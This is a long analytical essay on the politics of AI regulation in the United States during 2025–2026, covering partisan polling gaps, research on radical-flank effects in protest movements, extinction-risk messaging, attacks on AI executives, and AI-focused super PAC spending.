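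The surveys were also too early to measure the effect of Sacks's attack on Anthropic. Later polls asked mostly about AI itself rather than trust in the people or companies behind it. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the share of Republicans who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 53 per cent in February and March 2026 to 58 per cent in June and July. The rise may be due to chance, but there is no sign that attacks on safety researchers reduced Republican voters' demand for rules.

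One reason may be that people can worry about AI without trusting scientists. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, report that Democrats and Republicans differ in how much they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. Yet in October 2025, 49 per cent of Democrats and 47 per cent of Republicans thought AI would be very or extremely risky for society. Among people with little confidence in science as an institution, 53 per cent thought so, compared with 48 per cent of those with a lot. Part of that difference arises because Eom and colleagues measured confidence partly by whether people think science and technology benefit society.

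Discrediting experts may do less harm to AI regulation than it did to climate policy. Few people can detect a warming climate without scientists' measurements, but many have used a chatbot or fear for their jobs. Public worry can build support for a law on children's safety or layoffs. It helps less with rules for testing advanced models for dangerous abilities, because legislators can't write those rules without experts they trust.

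## Do radical protest and extreme warnings hurt moderate advocates?

Experts who endorse no political party can still lose credibility because of what others do for the same cause. A researcher who advises Congress on testing AI models can't control protesters who blockade an AI company or campaigners who tell the public that everyone will die. But if lawmakers see them all as one movement, they may stop listening to the researcher too.

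### The case against an AI safety movement

In September 2025 the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that organising a popular movement for AI safety would probably do more harm than good. PauseAI, a protest group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI, was growing at the time. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two early proponents of AI safety, were about to publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers about the danger of superintelligence.

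Leicht begins by arguing that nobody knows for certain which rules would make advanced AI safe, and that the best candidates change with the technology. An earlier movement might have demanded a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and Leicht considers such a pause unworkable by 2025. Experts can drop an outdated demand, but supporters who marched for it may feel betrayed. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because anyone could check whether deaths were falling. Nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction, so the leaders of an AI safety movement would struggle to justify changing their demands.

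Other causes could then take over the movement. Arguments about losing control of AI are complicated, so organisers would need to recruit people who are angry about jobs, inequality, the environment or technology companies in general. Those grievances are easier to campaign on, and politicians could respond to them with AI laws that do little to prevent catastrophe.

Leicht also thinks public support loses its force when it looks organised. When 5,000 people contact politicians, the politicians care less about those people's votes than about what the messages suggest about wider public opinion. In his view, public opposition contributed to the Senate's 99 to 1 vote against blocking state AI laws because senators believed the opposition was genuine. If a campaign's opponents can trace it to a few donors, they can dismiss even the people who would have complained anyway.

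Finally, experts would get the blame for what protesters do. Most people know little about AI safety, so a protest on the news may be the first they hear of it. Opponents could hold the whole field responsible for the protesters' excesses, especially if the same donors fund both protesters and experts. Leicht prefers narrow groups that each speak for a particular constituency, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on legislation against child sexual abuse material.

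Changing demands are a less serious problem for a movement with one simple aim, such as PauseAI's pause or Sanders and Casar's ban on superintelligence, though a stable demand can still be bad policy. Avoiding a movement would also not protect experts from the accusation, which critics were already making, that a few donors are behind their warnings.

### The case for a broader base

The main reply is that experts had already tried quiet persuasion, and it had stalled. In late 2025, Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* listed what insiders had achieved, including Joe Biden's executive order, Britain's AI Security Institute and parts of the European Union's AI Act. But Donald Trump had revoked the order, and the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its law.

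In 2026 Transformer argued that safety advocates needed a broader base. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told the publication that Congress would inevitably deal with AI, and that the organised groups that took part would shape the result. John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that campaigns on AI's dangers, wanted to recruit people worried about their children or about data centres near their homes. Extinction ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in a 2025 survey, so it might reach the legislative agenda only if a larger coalition supports it.

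The failure of the 2010 climate bill, which Theda Skocpol blamed partly on too little public pressure, gives this reply some support. But a broad coalition makes Leicht's fear of a takeover more realistic. People who join because of high electricity bills may leave once their bills fall, even if no one is testing AI models for dangerous abilities.

### What extreme tactics do to moderate groups

Leicht's claim that experts get the blame for protesters is the easiest part of his argument to test, because researchers have studied similar effects in other movements. A radical flank effect is a change in support for a movement's moderates caused by its most extreme members. Moderates might lose support by association or gain it by looking reasonable in comparison.

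Extreme protest usually makes the protesters themselves less popular. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020), in *The activist's dilemma*, ran six experiments on movements that used tactics such as blocking highways and vandalising property. Support for the movement fell in all six, and support for its cause fell in five. Support fell even among people who shared the protesters' politics. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that conservatives became less supportive of anti-abortion activists who blocked the entrance to a clinic, and liberals became less supportive of anti-Trump protesters who blocked traffic. Activists may not expect this. In a pilot survey of 121 activists, all but seven were at least somewhat willing to use extreme tactics, and they believed such tactics would win support.

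Moderates in the same movement may nevertheless benefit. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, asked 1,116 Americans to read about an animal rights group. Some read that it held peaceful marches, and others that it blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over streets and meat lorries, and sometimes advocated violence. Its aim also varied, from better farm conditions to a complete end to eating animals. Everyone then read the same description of a peaceful, moderate group. A second experiment used the same design with 1,656 people and two climate groups.

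When another group used extreme tactics, average support for the moderate group rose from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale in the animal rights experiment, and from 69.3 to 73.2 out of 100 in the climate experiment. Average willingness to attend the moderate climate group's events or sign its petitions also rose, from 48.9 to 53.1. These gains were small compared with the support the extreme groups lost. In the animal rights experiment, average support for the extreme group was 3.94 when it protested peacefully and 2.99 when it used extreme tactics.

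Republicans and Democrats reacted in the same way. The first group's aims made no significant difference to support for the moderate group, even when the first group wanted to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. If the same is true of AI advocacy, a peaceful campaign to ban superintelligence would not harm an organisation that only wants companies to test their models.

Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, surveyed 1,415 people before and after the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week in November 2022 disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. Support for Friends of the Earth, a long-established environmental organisation, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. It tended to rise more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil, as one would expect if the protest had caused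 the increase. But the researchers could not randomly assign people to hear about the protest, and a United Nations climate conference held at the same time may also have raised support. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil did not become more supportive of climate policies, so the protest may have helped Friends of the Earth without helping its cause.

*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes a larger experiment, which tested how a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens responded to four kinds of protest, from a peaceful march to damaging infrastructure. It found no evidence that a more moderate climate group gained support. The more extreme the protest, the more it reduced support for the group behind it and for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. Moderates therefore cannot count on looking better by comparison, and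 their policies may lose support even if their organisations do not.

Disruption can still increase attention to a problem. Boiled Frogs' *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* describes a British trial in which 2,573 people read a real news article about a disruptive environmental protest and 649 did not. Reading an article made the environment more salient to people.

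The evidence most relevant to a party split comes from Germany. In *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to classify opinions in 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments from eight outlets. They compared Fridays for Future, which mostly held authorised demonstrations, with Last Generation, which blocked roads and vandalised property. On left-leaning sites, every ten articles about Last Generation in the previous 30 days raised the odds of a more favourable comment about Fridays for Future by 7 per cent. On right-leaning sites, they lowered those odds by 5 per cent.

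These shifts did not last, and people who write comments are more politically engaged than most readers. But the pattern suggests that a radical group can help moderates among people who already sympathise with them and hurt them among everyone else, which an average across the whole public could hide. Germany has several major parties, so the reaction does not depend on a two-party system. The American experiments may have missed this reaction because participants read a plain description of each group instead of coverage from a news outlet that already disliked the movement.

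### Can people tell the groups apart?

Simpson and colleagues found that people saw the moderate group as less radical after reading about the extreme one, and so identified with it more. This comparison only works if people know there are two groups. Participants in the experiments read about both within minutes. Outside an experiment, someone may see only the protest, or hear from a hostile politician that both groups belong to the same organisation. Simpson and colleagues expect that linking the groups this way would reduce the benefit to moderates and could even harm them. A moderate group that publicly distanced itself from the extreme one might gain more, but they tested neither idea.

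Radicals and moderates are less clearly separated in AI safety than in British environmentalism. Friends of the Earth was well known decades before Just Stop Oil existed, whereas AI safety organisations are new and little known. Leicht accepts that vocal activists can help moderates if people see the two groups as clearly distinct, but he doubts that this is possible when the same funders support both.

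Some organisations have tried to keep their distance. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, hired Sherman to lead its public engagement but parted ways with him little more than two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the companies' laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI development down.

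All these studies measure the opinions of the public or of people who comment on the news. Leicht is at least as worried about officials, who may react differently. A Senate aide who has met an AI researcher can easily tell her from a protester, but the senator may still avoid her if opponents could use the association in a campaign ad. None of the experiments tests how lawmakers treat experts after a protest.

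### AI protests and the attacks of April 2026

AI protests have mostly been small and peaceful, and PauseAI forbids its members from breaking the law. In 2025 a few activists went on hunger strike, including Michaël Trazzi, who spent a week outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. A protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

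There have also been threats and violence. In late 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat allegedly made by an activist, reportedly a senior member of Stop AI, a group that opposes superintelligence. Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence, according to Transformer.

On 10 April 2026 an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, which he was allegedly trying to break into. Transformer reported that officers had found a manifesto listing the names and home addresses of other AI executives. The suspect had written online about existential risk from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat forum over the previous two years. Within 48 hours police also arrested two people for shooting at Altman's house, then released them while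 the investigation continued. The two reportedly had no connection to the first suspect.

PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Many people in AI safety also condemned the attack, while some social media users with no apparent link to the field celebrated it.

Those posts are a poor guide to public opinion. The Annenberg polls from 2026 are more useful because they came before and after the attack. They show no sign that the attack reduced Republican demand for rules, though much else happened between the polls. The attack could still have damaged the reputation of PauseAI or of AI safety researchers, which the poll question did not measure.

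Leicht expected opponents to use connections like the suspect's messages in PauseAI's forum. Transformer instead argues that political organising can give frightened and angry people a nonviolent outlet, and notes that decades of climate activism did not bring a matching rise in attacks on oil executives. The climate example is a reason to doubt that warnings of catastrophe reliably cause violence, but it does not show that a larger AI movement would prevent it.

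### Do extinction warnings fail?

Research on disruptive tactics provides little evidence about the effects of extreme warnings, because the two don't always occur together. For example, a scientist can warn of human extinction at a quiet committee hearing, and a protester can block a road over a data centre's water use.

There is fairly good evidence that extinction is a poor message for getting the public to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, to find out which would make people most likely to sign a petition, contact a representative or take similar action. In each of 15 questions, 1,063 Americans picked the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Extinction came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for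 most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method ranks messages against each other without showing whether any of them works. If all 18 made people want to act, one would still rank last. Choosing a message in a survey is also much easier than contacting a politician.

In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest, ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults and found a similar pattern. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms from AI scored 100, job losses 58 and extinction 14.

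Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to relate to a danger that nobody has experienced. They also draw on surveys by the Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion on AI and employs two of the researchers. In June 2025 Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Sixty per cent were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57 per cent about its effect on jobs. Respondents ranked AI itself below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem.

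But Trippenbach and colleagues note that around 60 per cent of respondents in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI. In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about AI's immediate harms. This is evidence against the complaint, common after the 2023 pause letter, that talk of extinction distracts the public from discrimination and other present problems.

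Extinction warnings can also persuade politicians without mobilising voters. ControlAI, a small campaign group, used them to persuade more than 100 British parliamentarians of different parties to publicly support AI safety measures. In the United States, Dario Amodei's warning won over the Republican Mike Rogers. These examples don't show how many other politicians such warnings put off.

A warning that Democrats and Republicans both ignore fails to mobilise people, but it doesn't widen the gap between the parties. Messages that do mobilise people could be more divisive. Messages about environmental harm came top in the British trial, but in the United States they would bring AI into an existing party dispute. Child safety looks less risky, since Trippenbach and colleagues describe it as a concern for both parties. Their messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump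 voters and the oldest participants, so some warnings of catastrophe may reach people whom advocates on the left would not.

An extinction warning might still divide the parties because of the remedy proposed with it, as the climate warning did in Campbell and Kay's experiment. People who warn that AI could kill everyone often ask for a ban or an international treaty, which many conservatives would dislike even if a Republican proposed it. Researchers could test this by showing voters from both parties the same warning with a ban, a milder remedy or no remedy, and comparing the partisan gap in concern about AI across the three versions.

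## How divided are the parties over AI?

The size of the partisan gap over AI depends on whether one measures worry about AI, opinions of AI companies, support for regulation, or the positions of politicians. News reports tend to mix these up. Members of Congress are much further apart than the people who elect them.

### Worry about AI

Republicans used to worry about AI more than Democrats did. Pew Research Center (2026) asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In 2023, 59 per cent of Republicans and 46 per cent of Democrats were more concerned. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that the figures were 50 and 51 per cent by June 2025, when Pew surveyed 5,023 adults. Each party's figures include independents who lean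 towards it. The Democratic figure had been 31 per cent in 2021. The parties agreed in 2025 because Democrats had become more worried and Republicans less so, which means the agreement might not last.

Agreement between the parties over AI may already have ended. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026, 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). In October, 46 per cent of Democrats and 34 per cent of Republicans were more anxious than hopeful about AI (Navigator Research, *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

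Neither poll repeated Pew's question, though, and people who say AI is moving too fast may partly be judging President Trump, who opposes slowing it down. In June and July, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,320 adults what effect AI would have on the country over the next ten years. The gap between the parties was much smaller, with 41 per cent of Democrats and 36 per cent of Republicans expecting a negative effect. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* shows that national opinion on Pew's question has hardly changed, with 50 per cent more concerned than excited in June 2025 and 52 per cent a year later.

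The gap between the parties also depends on the harm in question. In the Annenberg poll, 58 per cent of Democrats but only 37 per cent of Republicans expected AI to be bad for the environment. For jobs, the figures were 66 and 50 per cent. The parties were closer on children's safety online (66 and 57 per cent) and privacy (74 and 65 per cent). Similarly, in the AP-NORC poll, Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to want the government to protect workers and keep AI under human control. Republicans cared more about economic growth and competing with China, and Democrats more about the environment, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

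Democrats are only modestly more likely than Republicans to see AI as a threat to humanity. In April 2025, 60 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans told University of Massachusetts Amherst pollsters that AI would threaten the future of humanity, as Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues report in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. By September 2026, 73 per cent of Americans were concerned about AI as a possible threat to human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

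### Opinions of AI companies

The parties have moved apart more clearly over AI companies. In the 2024 Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the reputations of the most visible brands in the United States, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the gap had grown to 12 points by May 2026, and that Nvidia, Meta and X also had better reputations among Republicans.

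Pew found a gap of the same size when it asked a different question. In 2024, 60 per cent of Republicans and 59 per cent of Democrats had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By February 2026, the share had fallen to 53 per cent among Republicans and risen to 65 per cent among Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*.

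Campaigners for regulation are unlikely to have caused the whole divide. Criticism of the companies might explain why Democrats lost confidence in them, but not why Republicans gained it, unless Republicans were reacting against the critics. A simpler explanation is that Trump and the industry's executives embraced each other, with executives attending his inauguration.

Anthropic is an exception, with a partisan gap of 1 point. In early 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, because the company would not let the government use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Because of this dispute, Anthropic may have lost the advantage that other AI companies have among Republicans. But it first appeared in the ranking that year, so there is no earlier score to compare.

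### Support for regulation

Majorities of both parties want AI regulated, and on some questions they barely differ. On 15–18 May 2026 Fox News asked 1,002 registered voters whether regulation should give priority to protecting the public interest or to promoting innovation. Balara (2026) reports in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* that 83 per cent of Democrats and 77 per cent of Republicans chose protecting the public interest. In June the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters. Cawley (2026) reports in *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* that 82 per cent of Democrats and 77 per cent of Republicans wanted regulatory guardrails.

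The measured gap between the parties varies with the question asked. *Trump and AI*, an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15–16 September, asked whether their main priority was safety or innovation and found a gap of 7 points. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters, which ended on 5 October, asked about stricter government regulation and found a gap of 19 points, according to 蕃新聞's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. The table lists these results and others from the narrowest gap to the widest.

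| What people supported or agreed with | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety tests before release | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 72% | 72% | 0 |
| Not building powerful AI until people can control it | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 84% | 83% | 1 |
| Regulatory guardrails | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 82% | 77% | 5 |
| Protecting the public before promoting innovation | Fox News, May 2026 | 83% | 77% | 6 |
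| Safety before innovation | *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| Strict government regulation | UMass Amherst, April 2025 | 66% | 54% | 12 |
| More regulation than now | Navigator Research, October 2026 | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| Stricter government regulation | Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026 | 80% | 61% | 19 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% | 22 |
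| Limits on building data centres | Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026 | 69% | 43% | 26 |

The small gaps between the parties could be due to chance. If a poll of 1,000 people includes 400 supporters of each party, a five-point difference is within the usual margin of error. The polls also used different samples and methods, so wording doesn't necessarily explain all the variation. But Reuters/Ipsos asked the same people both of its questions, and the gap was 7 points wider for data centres, which involve the older dispute about energy and the environment.

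Republicans and Democrats mostly differ less over goals, such as safety, than over government. Republicans tend to be warier of regulation in general, and people asked about what the government has done may also be judging whoever is in power. In 2024, under Joe Biden, 70 per cent of Republicans and 54 per cent of Democrats told Pew they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, under Trump, the figure had fallen to 61 per cent among Republicans and risen to 74 per cent among Democrats, even though Democrats want the government to do more.

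This helps to explain the wide gap in the Annenberg poll. The parties differed because 31 per cent of Republicans, but only 12 per cent of Democrats, thought the government had done about the right amount to regulate AI. Only 9 per cent of Republicans and 8 per cent of Democrats thought it had done too much. Republicans who are content with Trump's approach might object to a stricter one, but very few Republicans want less regulation than there is now.

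Eichen and colleagues overstate the parties' agreement about regulation when they conclude from the UMass poll that the two are "of one mind". They found that party made no significant difference after controlling for race, education, gender, income, age and ideology. But most American liberals are Democrats and most conservatives are Republicans, so controlling for ideology removes much of what separates the parties. A senator deciding how to vote faces the unadjusted 12-point gap between Democrats and Republicans.

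Some of these polls come from organisations with a political interest. The AI Policy Institute wants stricter rules, and Navigator Research advises Democrats and their allies on what to say to voters. Pew, AP-NORC and Annenberg do not campaign on AI, and a Democratic and a Republican firm jointly ran the Fox News poll. The AI Policy Institute found a gap between the parties on guardrails close to the one Fox found on protecting the public, so there is no sign that it has hidden a party split. Its questions could still raise support in both parties, since few people would refuse a guaranteed "off switch" if they were not told of any drawbacks.

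The parties disagree more when safety might mean relying on other countries or falling behind them. In the Fox poll, about 60 per cent of Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while about 60 per cent of Republicans wanted it to act alone. A Politico poll in September found that 63 per cent of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but were split on whether to accept falling behind to reduce the risk. Trump voters were especially keen to keep the US lead over China and other countries, as Goddard (2026) reports in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*. A campaign for an international treaty would therefore start with a wider party gap than a campaign for domestic safety tests.

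### Left and right in other countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that AI requires regulation. Support was strong in all seven countries and did not differ significantly between left-wing and right-wing people.

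Participants also chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. They chose proposals that put safety first about 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. The preference for safety appeared in every country, although in China it was small enough that it could be due to chance. People who thought AI was risky preferred safety more strongly, while left–right ideology again made no clear difference.

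These results suggest that AI regulation is not naturally a left-wing cause. But Lundgren and Tallberg combined all seven countries when they tested the effect of ideology, which could hide a division in one of them. Americans in their study had no clear preference between national and international rules. A Fox News poll also found Americans evenly split, 51 to 49 per cent, because Democrats and Republicans mostly chose opposite answers.

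### Members of Congress

In 2026 Anusha Mathur, a journalist at NOTUS, collected public statements and bills on AI from 134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents in Congress. She classified nearly 70 per cent of the Republicans as generally positive about AI and nearly 60 per cent of the Democrats as generally critical. Fewer than 15 per cent of Republicans were critical, and fewer than 15 per cent of Democrats were positive. The rest had mixed views.

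Mathur acknowledges that this method was subjective. She usually counted a member who sponsored a bill for more safeguards as critical, and one who wanted deregulation to help AI grow as positive. The labels therefore measure views on regulation as well as on the technology. She also found too little material to classify more than half of Congress, and members who speak up about AI may hold stronger views than those who don't.

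She emailed every member to check how she had classified them, and the replies suggest that Republicans were more comfortable with their party's position. Several Democratic offices objected that "critical" was too simple, and the number of Democrats in that group fell by about a dozen. The only Republican office that asked for a change wanted to move from mixed to very positive. Some Democrats may worry about losing donations from the AI industry, or about the United States falling behind China.

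Democratic politicians share their voters' negative view of AI but hold it more strongly. In the Annenberg poll, 41 per cent of Democrats expected AI to be bad for the country and 15 per cent expected it to be good. Republican politicians mostly disagree with their voters. In the same poll, 36 per cent of Republicans expected AI's effect to be negative and 22 per cent expected it to be positive, yet Republicans in Congress were positive about AI by more than four to one. Mathur and Annenberg measured different things, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

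Congress was less divided two years earlier. In 2024 party leaders in the House appointed a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, who together endorsed 85 recommendations on AI. Seth Magaziner, a Democratic congressman, told NOTUS that Trump's decision to take a hands-off approach "really set things back". Magaziner has a reason to blame a Republican president, but his account fits Frances Lee's finding that presidents divide Congress when they take a position. The parties still agree on some AI legislation. The House voted 409 to 2 for the Take It Down Act, which bans publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones.

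Politicians may also be further apart than voters because they vote on details that polls leave out, such as who enforces a rule and whether people can sue companies that break it. If pollsters asked about a whole bill and named its sponsors, the gap between Republican and Democratic voters would probably be wider.

### Will voters follow their politicians?

Party-cue theory predicts that voters will move apart too, as Republicans learn that Trump and most of their representatives oppose strict rules.

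In September 2026 many Republicans had evidently not received a clear cue from Trump on AI. *Trump and AI* found that 77 per cent of them approved of his job performance, but only 40 per cent approved of his handling of AI policy, and 42 per cent weren't sure. Asked what Trump put first in AI, 42 per cent of Republicans said innovation and 28 per cent said safety. Voters can't follow a position they haven't noticed, so the narrow gap between the parties on many questions doesn't show that party cues are weak. The gap could widen once Trump's position becomes better known.

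Data centres are a better test, because Trump has openly supported building them. Between the two Annenberg polls, in February–March and June–July, the share of Republicans who opposed new data centres in their area still rose from 39 to 54 per cent. Among Democrats it rose from 57 to 69 per cent, so the gap between the parties narrowed slightly. People may rely less on party leaders when a technology affects their electricity bills or their neighbourhood. If so, Republicans might be more likely to follow Trump on rules for testing advanced models, whose effects they can't see for themselves.

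The same polls do not yet show a growing split over regulation in general. The gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who thought the government had done too little was 24 points in the first poll and 22 in the second. But the polls were only four months apart, and the climate gap took more than a decade to reach its current size.

Neither party has established issue ownership, which would mean that voters believe it handles AI better or cares more about it. Republicans had a small lead on AI in a September New York Times/Siena poll, according to Rothschild (2026) in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant advantage for Democrats among 1,074 likely voters. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted Democrats more, 21 per cent trusted Republicans more and 39 per cent trusted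 neither.

More voters now see AI as a priority. In December 2025, 7 per cent of Americans told Navigator Research that AI should be one of the top five priorities for the president and Congress. In October 2026, 21 per cent did, though 61 per cent named inflation and the cost of living. As AI gets more attention, more Republicans will hear what Trump thinks, which could turn some of them against regulation. But it will also become riskier for Republican politicians to oppose rules that most of their voters say they want, which could lead some politicians to support them. A third of Republicans in the Reuters/Ipsos poll already thought Trump's administration was not taking the risks of AI seriously enough.

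## Did campaigning on AI in 2025 and 2026 help or hurt regulation?

Republican leaders came out against strict AI rules before campaign groups spent much on AI in any election, so advocates' campaigns cannot have caused the original split over regulation.

### Biden's order and its repeal

Advocates acted first, with the pause letter of March 2023. Elon Musk signed it alongside academics, and it had no obvious party slant. That July, President Joe Biden's officials persuaded seven AI companies to promise safety tests before releasing new models. On 30 October Biden went further with an executive order. It required anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, more than any known model had used, to tell the government and share the results of safety tests. The order also told federal agencies to act against discrimination by algorithms, an issue that drew on an older dispute between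 the parties.

Donald Trump promised in December 2023 to cancel Biden's executive order on AI. In July 2024 the Republican platform made the same promise and accused Biden of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz endorsed Trump that month, partly because they disliked Biden's approach to AI and cryptocurrency. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. He kept the institute Biden's officials set up to test advanced models, but his administration removed "safety" from its name.

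The first strong party cue on AI rules therefore came from a president, as Frances Lee's research would predict. Advocates had some influence on the Biden administration through advisers their funders paid. But they were not campaigning for Democrats, and a public campaign with no party ties would not have stopped Trump from attacking his opponent's order.

Vice President JD Vance stated the new US position at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, where he told other governments that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The United States refused to sign the summit's joint declaration. Investors had made Vance's main arguments before he did.

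### The 99 to 1 vote

Industry moved first on preemption. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to protect AI companies from the growing number of state laws. In May House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI rules to Trump's budget bill, which passed the House 215 to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards she hadn't known about the ban and would have voted no if she had.

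The populist right, which distrusts large technology companies, then turned against the ban. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, attacked it on his show, and Senator Josh Hawley opposed it. Seventeen Republican governors asked Congress to remove it, and 40 state attorneys general from both parties had already objected. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect musicians and children, agreed on a five-year version with Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter. She withdrew her support a day later, after child safety groups and populist conservatives criticised the deal. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill, adopting an amendment by Blackburn and the Democrat Maria Cantwell.

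The opposition was smaller than that margin suggests. Cruz voted to remove his own proposal once he knew he had lost, and other supporters did the same. The ban was part of a budget bill, so it needed only a simple majority. With all 47 Democrats against it, four Republican votes were enough to defeat it, and those votes came from the populist right.

AI safety groups had also lobbied against the ban, but as a small part of a coalition of parents, musicians and state officials. Many members cared more about children or states' rights than about advanced AI. Still, a loud public fight protected the states' power to regulate by dividing Republicans.

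### Trump's order and the Sanders-Casar bill

Supporters of preemption tried again in late 2025 to add it to the annual defence bill, but congressional leaders left it out. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with laws the administration considered burdensome. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, objected that an executive order could not override state legislation. Industry and officeholders had worked together on the order, and David Sacks, the adviser who promoted it, was a technology investor.

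The proposed ban on superintelligence is the clearest case of advocates moving first. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. The signatories included Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Susan Rice, a national security adviser to Barack Obama. In September 2026 Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced a bill with a similar aim, but all its sponsors were on the left. According to the magazine Reason, the bill would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI.

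The bill gave left-wing sponsors to a cause with supporters on both sides, which is what people fear from polarising advocacy. But it came nearly three years after Trump first promised to cancel Biden's order, so it can't explain his party's resistance. It also didn't immediately drive away allies on the right. *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) described the backlash to AI that month as creating "strange bedfellows". A few weeks later Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House committee responsible for technology, said he supported a kill switch for AI models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*).

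### Three ways to spend money on AI politics

*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) describes the funders and results of three groups of super PACs that tried to influence the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, the industry's network, backed candidates in both parties who wanted light national rules in place of state laws. Public First also backed candidates in both parties, but chose those who wanted stronger rules. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together spent against politicians they considered too close to the industry, to discourage others from taking its money.

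| | Main funders | General election results |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Won safe seats; lost with Republicans in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina |
| Public First | Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei and its researchers | Four Democrats won; four of five Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Every candidate they opposed lost |

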